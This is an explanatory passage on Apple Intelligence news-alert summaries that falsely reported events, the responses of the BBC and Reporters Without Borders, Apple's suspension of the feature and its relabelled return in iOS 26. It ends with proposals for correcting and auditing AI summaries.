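In December 2024, the BBC complained to Apple about an Apple Intelligence alert falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. That month, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to suspend the feature. It argued that "AIs are probability machines" and are too immature to produce reliable news, according to Silicon Republic's *Reporters Without Borders calls for halt to Apple Intelligence news feature* (2024).

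Apple did not respond until 6 January 2025, three days after the Littler alert. Its statement, reprinted by Six Colors (2025), promised a software update that would "further clarify" when text was an AI summary, and pointed out that the feature was still in beta, or unfinished. The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* reports that Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, wanted Apple to withdraw the product because it was "clearly not ready".

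Until then, Apple had marked its summaries only with an icon showing an arrow and lines of text, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*. Daring Fireball (2025) objected that the icon's meaning wasn't obvious and that Apple's advertisements hid the "beta" status.

On 16 January, Apple went beyond the promised label and suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. For other apps, it kept the summaries, put them in italics and let users turn them off from the lock screen, as Silicon Republic explains. The BBC welcomed the suspension and said it looked forward to working with Apple on next steps. RSF wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline.

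RSF's demand was too strict, since no newspaper could meet it either. A more reasonable demand would have been that Apple publish the feature's error rate, with separate figures for likely and unlikely results, before switching it back on. Instead, Apple brought news summaries back in September 2025 with iOS 26 and said little about what had changed.

People who turn on the new version of Apple's news summaries see a red warning that summaries "may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to Gotechtor. Each news summary also has the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". After a month, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* found no reports of new controversies. Its writer couldn't recall seeing any errors, whereas he used to see about one a week.

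Apple's new label is easier to understand than the icon, but it is no better at stopping a false report than the "HOLD FOR RELEASE" marking on Bloomberg's obituary of Steve Jobs. Bloomberg's marking was addressed to staff who could still have stopped the story, while readers see Apple's label at the same time as the error. The label also appears on true and false summaries alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

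The label may still lead some readers to trust summaries less and open the original story. It also shows who wrote the text. Apple's false alerts had appeared beside the BBC's logo. Attributing them to Apple is fairer to the BBC and gives Apple more reason to prevent them.

### Correcting an alert that one person saw

After Mail Online published the wrong Knox verdict, other sites had copies and the regulator had a text to rule on. Bloomberg added notices to the articles whose AI summaries it corrected, so outsiders could count the corrections. A summary on a phone leaves much less evidence, because it disappears when the owner clears it and nobody else can look it up unless the owner takes a screenshot.

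A proper correction is difficult because the BBC doesn't know which phones displayed the false version. It can send another alert to everyone who uses its app, but most recipients would be reading a correction of something they had never seen, and some phones might summarize the correction too.

Apple asked users to report any "unexpected notification summary". That should work fairly well for a false summary like "Netanyahu arrested", because a surprised reader is likely to open the story and discover the mistake. It works badly for a false report that the favourite has won, because readers expect that result. The lack of complaints since the feature's return is therefore weak evidence that it no longer makes this error.

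Apple could rely less on complaints if each phone kept its news summaries, and the alerts they were based on, for a few days. The phone could compare the summaries with later alerts about the same event and display a correction if a summary had reported a false result. Users who agreed could also share a random sample with outside auditors, who would then see unsurprising errors as well as errors surprising enough for someone to notice.
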